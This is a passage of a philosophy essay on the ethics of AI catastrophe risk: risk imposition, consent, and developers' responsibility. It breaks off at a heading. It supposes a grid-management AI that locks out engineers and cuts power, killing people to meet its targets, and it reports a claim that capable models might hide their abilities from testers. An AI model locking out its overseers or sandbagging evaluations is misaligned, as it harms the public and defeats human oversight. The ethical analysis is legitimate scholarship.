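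A better explanation may be that people sometimes blame human victims but don't blame animals such as dolphins. A human cause can make people angry at the culprit, which raises what they offer, and suspicious of the victims, which lowers it. When the victims are animals, only the anger remains. Viscusi's results also fit this explanation, since people may blame flood victims for living on a flood plain but can hardly blame office workers for being at work when a bomb goes off. On this account, people would pay more to help victims of human-caused disasters if they were sure that the victims were innocent. Zagefka and colleagues' last study shows that innocence raises donations, but it didn't include a natural disaster for comparison.

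The public in the donor example did nothing to cause the gamble, so blaming them would be a mistake. Potential donors might still blame them, for instance by saying that people who use AI products brought the danger on themselves.

### What the extra money may be for

Outrage is the explanation most closely tied to wrongness, because people feel it about what someone did. Kahneman and colleagues describe an experiment in which 899 adults eligible for jury service read about companies whose products had injured people. Some participants rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was, others rated how severely it should be punished, and others set punitive damages in dollars. The cases ranked similarly on all three measures. But in a related experiment, participants were equally outraged whether the injury was mild or severe, though they punished the company more when it was severe.

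If outrage concerns the act and not the amount of harm, it is a poor basis for a bonus that grows with every death. It fits better with a fixed bonus for each wrongful act, which would hardly affect the donor's choice when 1,000 lives are at stake. A focus on the act would also explain why people can be as angry about a spill that kills a few birds as about one that kills thousands.

Dread gives the donor only an instrumental reason to prevent human-caused deaths, like the public anxiety that crime causes, and people can dread a plague as much as a terrorist. Lack of control doesn't separate wrongs from misfortunes either, because nobody chooses to be near an earthquake when it strikes. Exposing people to danger without their consent may be wrong in itself, but the surveys don't distinguish concern about that wrong from concern that the victims had no choice.

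People may also expect a human culprit to do harm again, which is another instrumental reason to stop him. That can't fully explain how people respond to human causes, though. Kahneman and Ritov cite experiments in which people favoured higher compensation for an injury caused by human action even when paying it could not deter anyone.

Some of the effect may just be a dislike of artificial things. *Would you rather be injured by lightning or a downed power line?* asked people to compare natural and artificial hazards with matching outcomes, and found a preference for the natural ones. The paper cites an earlier survey in which 45 per cent of respondents thought natural chemicals were generally less harmful than man-made ones. A power line can fall without anyone having acted wrongly, so this preference does not support the idea that wrongness matters. The preference is clearly a bias where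 it rests on a false belief about which chemicals are poisonous.

### Are these attitudes evidence about morality?

Siegrist and Sütterlin treat people's harsher judgement of human-caused harm as a bias. They attribute it to the affect heuristic, the habit of judging a danger by how one feels about it. Their strongest evidence is that participants rated nuclear power worse than solar power after reading identical information about the risks. Participants' feelings about nuclear power seem to have influenced how they interpreted the numbers.

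The experiment with the birds is less conclusive. The same number of birds died in each version, but judging one version worse is a mistake only if nothing except the outcome matters. Someone who thinks wrongdoing makes a death worse would give the same answer and deny that it was a mistake. Kahneman and Ritov note that, on economic logic, the value of keeping a good should not depend on how it might be lost. This doesn't settle the question either, because a person can value dolphins equally whatever threatens them and still think it more urgent to protect them from people.

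Showing people both versions together can help distinguish a considered value from a mistake. When people see several quantities side by side, they usually pay more attention to quantity, which suggests that ignoring it was an oversight. The outrage effect, however, seems to persist when people compare causes. Kahneman and Ritov found that it was larger in their earlier study, where the same people considered both causes, than when different people read about each one. Respondents who could see that only the cause differed apparently did not decide that it was irrelevant. They may have guessed what the researchers were looking for, and the two studies weren't identical, but this is some evidence that people think the cause matters.

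People give less to victims of human-caused disasters largely because of beliefs about the victims, and those beliefs are often false. If a donor learns that the refugees took no part in the war, she loses her reason for giving less. The outrage effect doesn't depend on a factual mistake in the same way, because people can know exactly how many birds will die and who is responsible, and still be angrier about the oil spill. So the donation studies are weak evidence against an extra reason to prevent wrongs, though they show that public generosity is an unreliable guide to whom we should help.

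The surveys gather intuitions from many more people than the philosophers did, but these are still intuitions. They are also weak evidence about the size of a bonus, because the answer depends so much on how researchers ask. When Kahneman and Ritov had visitors choose between paying for skin cancer check-ups and protecting dolphins, 42 chose the check-ups and 16 the dolphins. Among other visitors, who considered each cause separately, 40 offered more for the dolphins and 33 for the check-ups. The donor is choosing between two projects, so answers to direct choices like Viscusi's are more relevant to her than separate dollar amounts.

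None of these studies involved AI. An AI catastrophe would be artificial, frightening and outside its victims' control, so people might pay a great deal to prevent one even if they didn't care about wrongness. A survey could test for this by comparing two AI disasters with the same chance of killing the same number of innocent people. In the first, the developer would have taken every precaution and the public would have agreed to the risk. In the second, the developer would have acted recklessly without the public's consent. If respondents who could prevent only one chose to prevent the second, artificiality could not explain their choice, and wrongness would be a much more likely explanation.

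## Is imposing a risk already a wrong, even if no one is harmed?

Suppose nobody stops the developer in the donor example and, as was 99 per cent likely, nobody dies. Most people never learn that they were in danger. If the developer wronged them anyway, imposing the risk was a completed wrong, regardless of what happened next. If it did not wrong them, a donor who stopped the developer would probably have prevented no wrong.

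Bowen (2022) discusses a smaller case of the same kind in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*. Shooter plays Russian roulette on her housemate, Target, while Target is asleep. The chamber is empty, and Shooter never does it again. If Target found out, she might be frightened, buy a lock or move out, but she would suffer those harms only because she found out. Philosophers call this a pure risk because the threatened harm never happened and Target didn't know about the risk.

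### When only the outcome counts

On the simplest harm-based account, a risky act wrongs someone only if it harms her. If Target is unharmed, Shooter still behaved terribly and deserves blame, but Target has no complaint of her own. The same would be true of a developer who imposes a risk on the public but, by luck, harms no one.

Thomson's essay *Imposing Risks* describes a woman who turns on her stove and, by a freak accident, causes her neighbour's death. Thomson held that the woman was permitted to turn on the stove but ought not to have caused the death. These claims are hard to accept together, because turning on the stove is all she did. According to McCarthy's *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (1997), Thomson also found it very hard to see what is wrong with judging risky acts by their actual consequences, though she did not endorse the idea.

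Nobody can know an act's actual consequences when deciding whether to do it, so John Oberdiek's *Imposing Risk* (2017) bases risk on the evidence. According to a review in the online law journal Jotwell, he thinks people have a duty to take reasonable care to find out how dangerous an act is, and that we should judge the risk by what a reasonable person would believe after taking that care.

Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, some physicists on the Manhattan Project had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, recounts that most of them thought this very unlikely, but that a report on the question still called further work "highly desirable". We now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited. The test therefore never put humanity at risk in this way if only the facts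 matter, but it did if the evidence matters, because the people in charge could not yet rule the disaster out.

In negligence law, a careless person who endangers someone without harming them does not have to pay damages. Adar and Perry (2022), in *Negligence Without Harm*, describe this principle of "no harm, no foul" as one of the most fundamental in negligence law, although they challenge it. The rule doesn't necessarily support the harm-based account, because the law may require no damages simply because there is nothing to repair, even if the person acted wrongly. Lewinsohn (2024), in *‘I didn’t know it was you’*, quotes the American judge Benjamin Cardozo, who thought that someone who speeds through a crowded street acts wrongly towards other travellers whether or not he hits them.

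Another harm-based account appeals to expected harm. Shooter acted wrongly because she created a serious chance of death for no good reason, even though the chamber was empty. This avoids the problem of luck, but the account needs a way to separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, since so many useful activities might hurt somebody. *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts* (2015) argues that a requirement of harm to others cannot do this. The obvious alternative is to compare expected costs with expected benefits. A developer's gamble would then be wrong if its expected costs to society exceeded its expected benefits, even if it turned out well. But a wrong of this kind gives the donor no reason to stop the gamble beyond the expected deaths she has already counted.

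### Is being at risk itself a harm?

Some philosophers still explain the wrong in terms of harm, arguing that Shooter did harm Target. Finkelstein (2003) defends this view in *Is Risk a Harm?*. As Bowen explains her argument, people want not to be in danger, so if a person's wellbeing depends even partly on getting what she wants, Shooter makes Target worse off by endangering her.

Critics ask which desires count. If a person's actual desires count, a risk doesn't harm someone who is indifferent to it. If what counts is what she would want with full information, the risk seems to disappear, because she would know that the chamber was empty. Bowen thinks Finkelstein can answer this. He imagines wanting a slice of cherry pie without knowing that he has an allergy that causes a reaction half the time. We can ask what he would want if he knew about the allergy but not whether he would react this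 time.

Oberdiek explains the wrong as a loss of safe options, which leaves people less able to direct their own lives. Somebody who buries a landmine in a park takes safe routes away from its visitors, including those who happen to walk around the mine. This explanation seems odd for Target, who was asleep and not choosing anything. It fits the case of an AI developer better, since a person who might die wherever she goes has no safe option left.

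Bowen rejects both explanations and concludes that risk is harmful in few cases, if any. Rowe's *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm* (2021) also challenges Finkelstein and Oberdiek. Stefánsson's *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm* defends the claim in its title against Rowe. In Stefánsson's example, Beth has a heart condition that could kill her under enough stress. She never experiences that much stress and never finds out about the condition. If she is still worse off for having it, a pure risk can harm someone.

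The donor doesn't need to settle this dispute. Beth's heart condition is nobody's fault, and an outbreak of disease also frustrates people's desire to be safe and takes away safe options. If danger is a harm in itself, the AI project and the disease project would spare the same number of people from that harm, so neither that harm nor the expected deaths favor one project over the other.

Placani's *When the Risk of Harm Harms* (2017) argues that someone who intentionally endangers another person without her consent denies her moral status by treating her as if she didn't matter. A virus can't do this, so the argument would distinguish the two projects. But if Shooter's game is objectionable because it is disrespectful, it seems wrong whether or not we also call the disrespect a harm.

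### Wronging people without harming them

McCarthy argues that people have a right that others not impose risks of harm on them, a claim he calls the Risk Thesis. He measures how much a risk burdens someone by multiplying the size of the harm by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of a ten-unit harm is therefore as great a burden as a certain one-unit harm. He assumes that expected consequences, not actual ones, determine whether an act is permissible. In his example, Shooter infringes Target's right when she pulls the trigger, whether or not the chamber is loaded.

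His main argument for this right is that it explains other things we believe about risk, such as why scientists may expose a volunteer to radiation but not a stranger, and why governments may punish people for endangering others. It also explains why a passer-by may use force against Shooter, if the force is necessary and proportionate to the danger. However, permission to use force is not an extra reason to intervene. A passer-by could have that permission and still have no more reason to save Target from Shooter than to save Beth from an equally probable heart attack.

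Kumar (2018), in *Risking Future Generations*, reaches a similar conclusion through contractualism, which judges conduct by rules that nobody could reasonably reject. In his example, a driver speeds past a parent teaching a young child to ride a bike. The car misses them both, but Kumar thinks the driver wronged them. On his account, we compare people's reasons for wanting to drive like that with others' reasons for wanting protection from it, discounted by how likely an injury is. The reasons for protection are stronger, so people could reasonably reject a rule that allowed such driving. By breaking the rule against it, the driver fails to treat the parent and child as people to whom she owes a justification.

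On Kumar's view, an injury may affect what the driver owes the people she put at risk, but not whether she wronged them. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that a contractualism that judges risks in advance can't explain why people injured by useful but risky practices should be compensated. Someone who accepts Kumar's view may therefore need another principle to explain compensation when someone is injured.

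A third mechanism is domination, or arbitrary power over other people. In *Ethical risk for AI*, Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) draw on an account by Maheshwari and Nyholm. Whoever decides about a risk dominates the people exposed to it if they depend on her, have less power than she does, and cannot limit how she uses her power. Maheshwari and Nyholm's example is a trial of driverless taxis. The passengers chose to ride, and the company is accountable to them. Pedestrians and other drivers did not choose to take part and can't stop the trial, except by campaigning to make it illegal, so the company dominates them.

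Target is completely at Shooter's mercy, so domination explains why the game wrongs her. Ordinary driving is different, because traffic laws restrain drivers, and citizens can press for stricter laws. Domination also explains why people might object to a small risk when someone imposes it without accountability. But it doesn't determine how large a risk an accountable person may impose.

### Would a right against risk forbid making toast?

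If every risk infringed a right, and infringing a right were never permissible, people could do almost nothing, not even drive to work. In an example from *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, someone making toast creates a tiny risk, perhaps one in billions, that another person will die in a fire. Nobody thinks the person at risk has a right to stop the other from making toast.

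McCarthy replies that rights are not absolute. Suppose you need a little of your neighbour's medicine to save your life, and she has plenty to spare but is away. You may take some, but you owe her compensation, which suggests that you justifiably infringed her right. The heavier the burden on the person whose right you infringe, the more good you must do to justify the infringement. The benefits of ordinary driving easily justify its small risks. Speeding usually doesn't do enough good, though it might if you are taking a badly injured person to hospital. Some risks may be so severe that no benefit could justify them.

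Others would say that people have a right only against high risks. McCarthy objects with a case about Smith, who wants to avoid paying for the safe disposal of a poisonous chemical. If he dumps it in a pond, his neighbour Bloggs will face a one-in-100,000 chance of death. If he pours it into a river, a million people will each face a one-in-a-million chance. If the threshold for a high risk lies between these two probabilities, Smith infringes a right by using the pond but not by using the river, even though the expected number of deaths is 0.00001 for the pond and one for the river.

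Lewinsohn finds a rule in Cardozo's reasoning that also protects the people by the river. If an act creates an unreasonable risk that someone who drinks from a certain source will be harmed, whoever does it owes a duty of care to everyone who drinks there, however small each person's own risk. Lewinsohn doubts that individual rights can explain such rules. But the rule shows that someone can claim to have been wronged even when her own chance of being hurt was tiny.

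A sliding scale of benefits doesn't explain why motives seem to matter. Suppose I drive through the countryside on Sundays for fun, and this gives Jones, who lives by the road, a one-in-a-million chance of death. That seems fine. But many people think it would be impermissible for me to get the same pleasure from playing Russian roulette on Jones with a million-chamber gun, although the risk and the benefit are the same. McCarthy suggests that they are probably responding to the player's intentions. Nozick pointed out that roulette isn't productive, or an ordinary or important part of people's lives.

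Another reply appeals to fair shares of risk. Sven Ove Hansson has proposed that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it belongs to an equitable system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Drivers endanger each other a little, and about equally, and they can all get around. Even people who can't drive benefit from ambulances and deliveries, whereas nobody gets a comparable benefit from letting housemates play Russian roulette on each other.

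### A 5 per cent chance of killing everyone

Suppose an AI developer takes a 5 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth, and no one is harmed. The gamble carried 400 million expected deaths. If people are wronged only by actual harm, the developer wronged nobody. On McCarthy's measure, it imposed a risk on each person 50,000 times as great as the one the Sunday driver imposed on Jones. Unlike the roulette player, the developer was trying to make something useful, but only an enormous benefit could justify a risk of that size. Kumar would ask whether anyone could reasonably reject a rule that lets companies take such gambles, and a person with little to gain from AI clearly could.

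Häggström compares AI developers to a taxi driver. You are in the back seat with your two closest relatives when a bridge starts to rise in front of the car. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but has a 1 per cent chance of killing all four of you. You would refuse. Häggström thinks Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had even more reason for restraint when deciding whether to release GPT-5 in August 2025. The chance of disaster was not reliably known, far more lives were at stake, and Altman, unlike the driver, had not asked the people he might be putting at risk.

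The comparison is strongest on permission. Häggström accepts that the potential benefits of AI are much greater than five minutes, so a separate argument is needed to show that they are not great enough to justify the risk. An unreliable estimate also doesn't show that the risk is high.

Hansson distinguishes three roles in any risk: the person who decides about it, the person who benefits and the person who is exposed. Douglas and colleagues use these roles to identify who depends on whom. Their examples are driverless taxis and surgical tools, but the same questions apply to catastrophes. It is worrying when whoever decides also benefits while someone else bears the danger, because the decision-maker then has less reason to be careful. A disaster that killed everyone would kill the AI developer's executives too, so they have more reason for care than a factory owner who pollutes a distant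 river. But sharing a danger doesn't entitle anyone to impose it, just as a taxi driver isn't entitled to endanger passengers because he would die in the same crash.

The 5 per cent figure is not extreme, since people in the field have given higher ones. In August 2025, Häggström put current risk levels "well into the realm of double-digit percentages". Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, put the risk at between 10 and 25 per cent in a 2023 interview. Also in 2023, Altman described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and he, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI.

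These are personal judgements about where AI development as a whole might lead, not measurements, and not estimates for any one company's next model. They still matter to whether the risk is wrongful, because a developer whose leader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe can't claim that nobody could have foreseen it, even if the estimate turns out to be far too high.

Häggström thinks developers should have to show that a model's risk is small before they release it. He argues that their safety tests can't show this, because no finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet, and a capable model might hide its abilities from its testers. If he is right, a developer could follow its own safety procedures carefully and still not know whether it was imposing a 5 per cent risk or a negligible one.

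### Could the benefits justify the gamble?

The best defence of the developer is that it might also save the people it endangers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction that a person would accept from continued AI development, and puts his own at 2 per cent. According to Häggström, Aaronson reasons that many other things threaten to destroy humanity, and that the hope of AI saving us from them is worth a risk of that size.

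By this reasoning, even a 5 per cent risk of AI causing extinction could be worth taking. Suppose humanity has a 10 per cent chance of extinction from other causes, and a successful AI system would reduce that to 4 per cent. If the developer gambles, the total chance of extinction is 5 per cent plus 4 per cent of the remaining 95, or 8.8 per cent, which is lower than the original 10. It is hard to see how the gamble burdens people if it improves each person's chances of survival.

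But the benefits usually promised are medicine and prosperity, which would not reach everyone equally. Suppose a seriously ill man has a 30 per cent chance of dying in the next ten years, and new medicines would cut it to 10 per cent. Taking the gamble reduces his overall risk to 14.5 per cent. A healthy child might have a 1 per cent chance of dying, which the medicines would cut to 0.5 per cent, but the gamble raises her overall risk to about 5.5 per cent. The man may want the developer to go ahead, but the child's parents can reasonably object. On Kumar's view, large gains for other people don't simply cancel the parents' objection, because a rule has to be justifiable to each person it affects.

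The defence also depends on what the developer would do instead. If it could produce the same medicines five years later at a tenth of the risk, the extra danger only brings them five years sooner, and the developer has to justify that danger by what people would lose by waiting. The ill man might lose everything, while the child would lose very little.

Häggström also warns about applying a Faust parameter to one model at a time. If a 2 per cent risk is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6 and for every model that rival companies release. After 35 such gambles, humanity would more likely than not be extinct. At 5 per cent each, it would take only 14. Each developer could truthfully say that its model was no riskier than the last, even though together they imposed a risk that none of them would defend.

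### Has the public consented?

Consent could make it permissible to impose even a serious risk. If a patient agrees to an operation that has a 5 per cent chance of killing her, the surgeon does not wrong her by operating, even if she dies. If he operated without asking, he would wrong her even if the operation improved her chances. So expected benefits may not be enough to justify imposing a risk on people who could have been asked.

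McCarthy thinks people who impose risks should generally seek consent, even when the benefits already justify the risk, unless asking would be too burdensome. Asking is often too burdensome when an activity imposes very small risks on very many people. An AI developer can't ask eight billion people one by one either, but that excuse seems weaker when the risk to each person is large. Drivers don't need each pedestrian's permission partly because each pedestrian has so little at stake.

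Requiring everyone's consent would also let any one person veto a large project. Häggström cites Hansson's objection that anything less than unanimous consent is not informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Häggström concludes that this medical standard doesn't suit engineering projects that affect whole societies. He thinks AI companies should have democratic consent instead, which would require well-informed voters and elections in which AI risk was a central issue, but he saw neither in August 2025.

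Using a chatbot doesn't show that someone consents to the risk of an AI catastrophe, though its developer might say it does. She would be in just as much danger if she cancelled her subscription. Passengers in a driverless taxi, by contrast, do accept some risk by getting in, because they could avoid that risk by not riding. Häggström also cites polls suggesting that, at least in the West, a majority would like to slow the race towards superintelligence. Although polls are not votes, these make it less plausible that people have tacitly consented.

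How far democratic approval could remove the wrong of imposing a risk depends on why imposing it is wrong. If the problem is domination, approval could remove the wrong entirely, because the developer's power would no longer be arbitrary. If each person has her own right against risk, people who voted against the risk have not waived theirs, and the developer still needs a benefit large enough to justify overriding those rights. American voters also couldn't decide for people in other countries. Placani notes that a risk-loving community might tolerate activities that a more cautious one would not. An AI catastrophe could kill members of both.

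### What a bystander can still prevent

If imposing a risk is already a wrong, a donor can prevent that wrong only by stopping the risk from being imposed or by reducing it. Suppose a developer releases a dangerous system, and a month later an emergency team shuts it down just before it kills anyone. A donor who paid for the team has saved lives, but the developer had already wronged the public. If people are wronged only when they are actually harmed, the team also prevented the developer from wronging anyone, so any extra reason to prevent wrongs would apply to the rescue as well.

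Endangering people and killing them may be two separate wrongs, as attempted murder and murder are. If so, the emergency team would prevent the second wrong but not the first, provided that the deaths would have counted as the developer's doing even if it never intended the system to behave that way. Kumar would deny that killing is a second wrong, because he regards harming someone as the same kind of risky conduct with a worse result.

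Counting the imposition of a risk as a wrong in itself need not make the AI project more valuable. The donor's money has only a 1 per cent chance of saving anyone, but it is certain to prevent a wrongful risk if it stops the gamble. On McCarthy's measure, though, giving 100,000 people a 1 per cent chance of death is as serious a burden as killing 1,000. If the extra reason grows with that burden, the bonus is 1,000 × b whether the wrong lies in the risk or in the deaths. The bonus would be larger only if endangering people had some further weight of its own. In that case, stopping enough reckless drivers who hit nobody could outweigh saving a life, which is the same problem that harmless lies raise.

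Making a gamble smaller can matter even if the developer still takes it. Better security that cut the risk from 5 per cent to 1 per cent would make the burden on each person a fifth as great. Imposing the remaining risk might still be wrong, but it would be a less serious wrong, and if the benefits were large enough it might not be wrong at all. Some protections that people usually think of as limiting damage also make the gamble smaller. If the donor stockpiles vaccines against an AI-designed pathogen before the release, and the developer knows about them, the release imposes a smaller risk. If she keeps the stockpile secret, it saves just as many lives, but the developer still takes what it believes to be the larger gamble. Someone who judges risks by the developer's evidence would say that the donor has reduced the harm without making the wrong any less serious.

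With AI, the chance to prevent the wrong may also pass earlier than people expect. Häggström notes that a company has to run a model internally to test it, and that a model skilled at manipulation could be dangerous to its testers. If so, a campaign that begins when the company announces a release is too late to stop it from imposing that first risk, but can still stop it from imposing a larger one by giving millions of people access.

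## If an AI system causes a catastrophe nobody intended, has its developer done it?

Suppose a developer sells an AI system that manages a country's power grid. It has targets for grid stability, and one winter it starts meeting them by cutting off whole regions and locking out the engineers who try to reconnect them. The cold kills 100,000 people. Nobody at the company wanted this or foresaw it. This is an emergent AI catastrophe, a disaster that results from an AI system's own behaviour and that its developer neither intended nor specifically foresaw.

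Suppose an AI system has cut the power after its release, and a donor is deciding whether to pay for an emergency team to restore it. Even if the developer already wronged the public by exposing it to the risk, she still needs to know whether deaths from the outage would also be the developer's doing. If they would, the team would be preventing killings. If they would be nobody's doing, she has the same reason to pay for the team as she would if a blizzard had cut the power.

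### Four ways to describe the developer's part

Philippa Foot's account, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, considers how a person is related to the sequence of events leading to a harm. The person may start the sequence, keep it going when it would otherwise have stopped, remove a barrier that would have stopped it, or fail to step in. Foot counts starting or sustaining a sequence as doing harm. She calls removing a barrier "enabling" and treats it as a way of allowing harm.

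Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland treat enabling harm as distinct from both doing and allowing it. As Woollard explains their view, in a clear case of doing harm, a person did something relevant to the harm, and an unbroken causal process connects her action to it. In a case of enabling, she did something relevant, but the causal process is incomplete. Barry and Øverland think people should sacrifice more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid merely allowing it, and more still to avoid doing it.

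| Description | Causation | Foresight | Control | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing harm | A process that the developer starts or sustains leads to the deaths | Not needed | The developer could have acted differently | Not needed |
| Enabling harm | The developer removes a barrier to a process that then kills people | Not needed | The developer could have left the barrier alone | Not needed |
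| Failing to prevent harm | Something else kills people, and the developer does not stop it | Not needed, but ignorance may excuse the developer | The developer could have stepped in | Not needed |
| Accident | Any of the above | Nobody could reasonably have foreseen the harm | Reasonable care would not have prevented it | Ruled out |

Calling the deaths an accident means that nobody was at fault, but it doesn't settle who caused them. If a driver unknowingly hits a pedestrian and he dies, she has killed him, even if she drove perfectly. So the developer's good intentions don't show that it killed nobody.

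The same developer can also fit several descriptions at different times. It starts a harmful sequence when it switches on the grid system, enables harm if it disables a utility's manual override, and fails to prevent harm if it hears about the first blackout and does nothing.

On Warren Quinn's view, doing nothing sometimes counts as killing. In his example, you are on a train on your way to rescue some drowning people, and you notice a person tied to the track ahead. You could stop the train, but you let it run because you want to reach your destination. Quinn thinks you kill the person on the track, because the train is acting as your agent. If you had some other reason for not stopping it, and would not have minded someone else doing so, you would only have let him die. By this test, a developer kills people if it leaves the grid system running during the blackouts because it wants the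 revenue, but only lets them die if its engineers are busy with another emergency and would be glad if somebody else shut the system down.

The developer also differs from a bystander because it released the system. In a case called Poisoner, a woman has poisoned a teapot and can still warn the man who will drink from it. If she can't both warn him and save five drowning strangers, it seems she must warn him, although a bystander should save the five. But she may not drive over an unconscious person to deliver a warning, even if five people are about to drink the tea. Letting your own earlier act kill someone therefore seems worse than letting someone die from another cause, but less bad than killing someone now. Unlike the donor, a developer that can still shut down its grid system is in the poisoner's position.

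### A product, an animal or a person

How far the catastrophe counts as the developer's doing also depends on what kind of thing the system is. If it is a mere product, it resembles a badly built dam. Suppose a builder uses cheap concrete, the dam bursts after heavy rain, and the reservoir drowns a village. No one else's choice intervened between the builder's work and the deaths, and without the dam there would have been no reservoir above the village. The builder killed the villagers, and he did so wrongly because he could have known that the concrete was too weak.

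The case would be different if he had built a flood wall that gave way when a river rose. The river would have flooded the village without the wall, so he failed to protect the villagers but did not create the danger. An AI system that misses the signs of a coming storm is like the flood wall. The grid system is like the reservoir, because the threat did not exist until the developer built the system.

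The system may instead be an agent without moral responsibility, one that pursues goals and adjusts its behaviour to achieve them but can't understand that killing people is wrong. It would then be more like a tiger that escapes from a zoo. The tiger acted on its own, and the keeper didn't choose whom it would attack. But tigers can't act wrongly, so if anybody wronged the victims, it was the keeper. If he left the gate open, most people would blame him for the deaths as readily as they blame the builder.

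A developer usually has more influence over its system than a zoo has over a tiger, because the developer trains the system rather than just confining it. A closer comparison is a man who gives his dog a treat whenever it brings back a neighbour's shoe, and never checks how the dog got it. If the dog bites the neighbour to get a shoe, the owner didn't intend the bite, but he encouraged the behaviour that led to it.

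Eggert (2023), in *Autonomised harming*, finds it unsatisfying to say that people harmed by self-driving cars or autonomous weapons are simply unlucky, like people struck by lightning. Being run over by an autonomous car, she argues, is not like being hit by a trolley that the wind set moving. She accepts that it is also not like being hit by a reckless driver, and she doesn't settle how a machine without duties could violate anyone's rights. Her objection is persuasive when someone built or used the car carelessly. If everyone involved took proper care and the public had agreed to the risk, it is less strange to call the victim unlucky.

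Finally, the system may be a responsible agent, able to understand moral reasons and act on them. The developer is then more like a locksmith who carelessly loses a customer's keys. If a burglar finds the keys and uses them to get in and murder her, the locksmith has made the murder possible but hasn't committed it.

### When does an intervening agent make a difference?

Courts often treat a free, informed and deliberate act by a second person as breaking the chain of causation from the first person's act. The burglar's choice can therefore reduce the locksmith's responsibility in a way that the rain can't reduce the builder's. But the locksmith would bear more responsibility if the burglar were a child, or if someone had tricked or forced the burglar into it. He would also bear more if he knew what the burglar was planning, or if his job was to guard the house.

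An AI developer has trouble using this defence even if its system is a responsible agent. Some philosophers argue that no machine could be fully responsible, because its designers determine the beliefs and desires behind its choices. On that view, the developer is like someone who hypnotised the burglar. The argument is weaker if designers set only very general aims and the system works out the rest. Parents also shape their children's values, and we don't say that a murderer's parents killed his victims. But developers, unlike parents, can test their creation thousands of times before releasing it and shut it down if its behaviour alarms them.

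The developer may also have promised to guard against its system's choices. If the developer assured the utilities that the system would never lock out their engineers, it can't excuse a lockout by saying that the system decided to do it.

Existing theories may not settle every case. In *The New Trolley Problem*, Fiona Woollard argues that the distinction between doing and allowing applies to driverless cars in importantly different ways than to human drivers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks that how it applies to designers and users of machines depends partly on norms that people have yet to establish. Suppose regulators make utilities responsible for keeping a manual override. A blackout that happens because a utility removed its override would then be less clearly the developer's doing than one that happens because the developer disabled the override.

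### Why foreseeability matters

A person can do harm without foreseeing it, but foresight affects whether doing it was wrong. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argue that the distinction between doing and allowing would otherwise lead to paralysis. Almost anything a person does, even driving to the shops, may set off a chain of events that kills somebody in the distant future. If doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, it seems everyone should do as little as possible. Charlotte Unruh replies that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it only when, judged beforehand, the act increases somebody's risk of harm.

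Unruh's reply excuses the shopper because she is as likely to prevent a distant death as to cause one. It would also excuse the inventor of a pocket calculator that somehow contributed to a war a century later. It does not excuse a developer whose staff think its system might cause a disaster, even if they have no idea what kind.

The answer depends largely on how precisely the developer had to foresee the danger. Nobody at the company predicted midwinter blackouts, but its engineers may have known that systems trained to hit a target sometimes hit it in ways nobody wanted. Similarly, a zookeeper can know that a tiger is dangerous without knowing which visitor it will attack. But every manufacturer knows that its product might hurt someone somehow, and this can't make every injury foreseeable in the relevant sense. One sensible test is whether the developer knew enough to take precautions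 that would have worked. For example, a shut-off switch outside the system's reach would have ended the blackouts, whatever made the system start them.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn can do harm for which nobody is responsible. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. With ordinary machines, we can use this principle to decide who is responsible. If you burn down your house while using a candle normally, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

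Matthias gives the example of a lift that learns to adapt to the traffic in an office tower. One day it strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses a meeting, at great expense. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory, so nobody could have predicted what it did. The mistake wasn't a manufacturing defect either, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias thinks that giving up such machines is unrealistic, and that society therefore faces a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't fill.

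In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about a weapon that chooses its own targets and commits what would be a war crime. It seems unfair to blame the programmers, who could not control its choices, or the officer who sent it into battle. Blaming the weapon makes no sense either, because nobody can punish it. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, since someone must be able to answer for deaths in war. If he is right, the developer still does wrong by releasing a machine whose killings nobody can answer for.

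The most direct reply is that people can be responsible for an earlier choice. Matthias admits in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts if it did not properly warn buyers of the dangers, but he calls this "a different point". It is close to the main point for an AI catastrophe, because the developer of the grid system could not control the blackouts once they began but did control whether to sell the system. Matthias adds that there may have been no safer lift to sell. That might excuse selling a lift that sometimes keeps people waiting, but a company with no safe way to automate a power grid can leave the job to engineers.

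Other philosophers reply that there are several kinds of responsibility, and a gap in one need not be a gap in all. Even if it would be unfair to blame the developer's engineers for the blackouts, they may still have to explain publicly what happened and make sure it doesn't happen again. Porter (2021), in a thesis on unforeseen harms from autonomous systems, defines the Standard View as the commonsense belief that humans are responsible for such harms. She acknowledges that the lack of foresight makes this belief harder to defend.

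Eggert thinks the hardest problem is a trade-off rather than the gap itself. Suppose human drivers in some country would kill 1,000 people a year and self-driving cars would kill 100. The cars would save 900 lives a year, but there may be nobody who owes the 100 victims' families an apology or compensation for a wrong. She thinks that kind of justice has value in itself and must be weighed against the lives saved. Saving a small enough number of lives might not justify losing it, but saving 900 a year surely would.

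Matthias and Sparrow are mainly concerned with blame, whereas the donor wants to know whether anyone acts wrongly. A person can act wrongly without being blameworthy. A nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug because somebody switched the labels has done something that, given the facts, she should not have done, but nobody should blame her. So even if nobody could rightly be blamed for the deaths an AI system caused, the donor might still have extra reason to prevent them.

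### Who is driving the ambulance?

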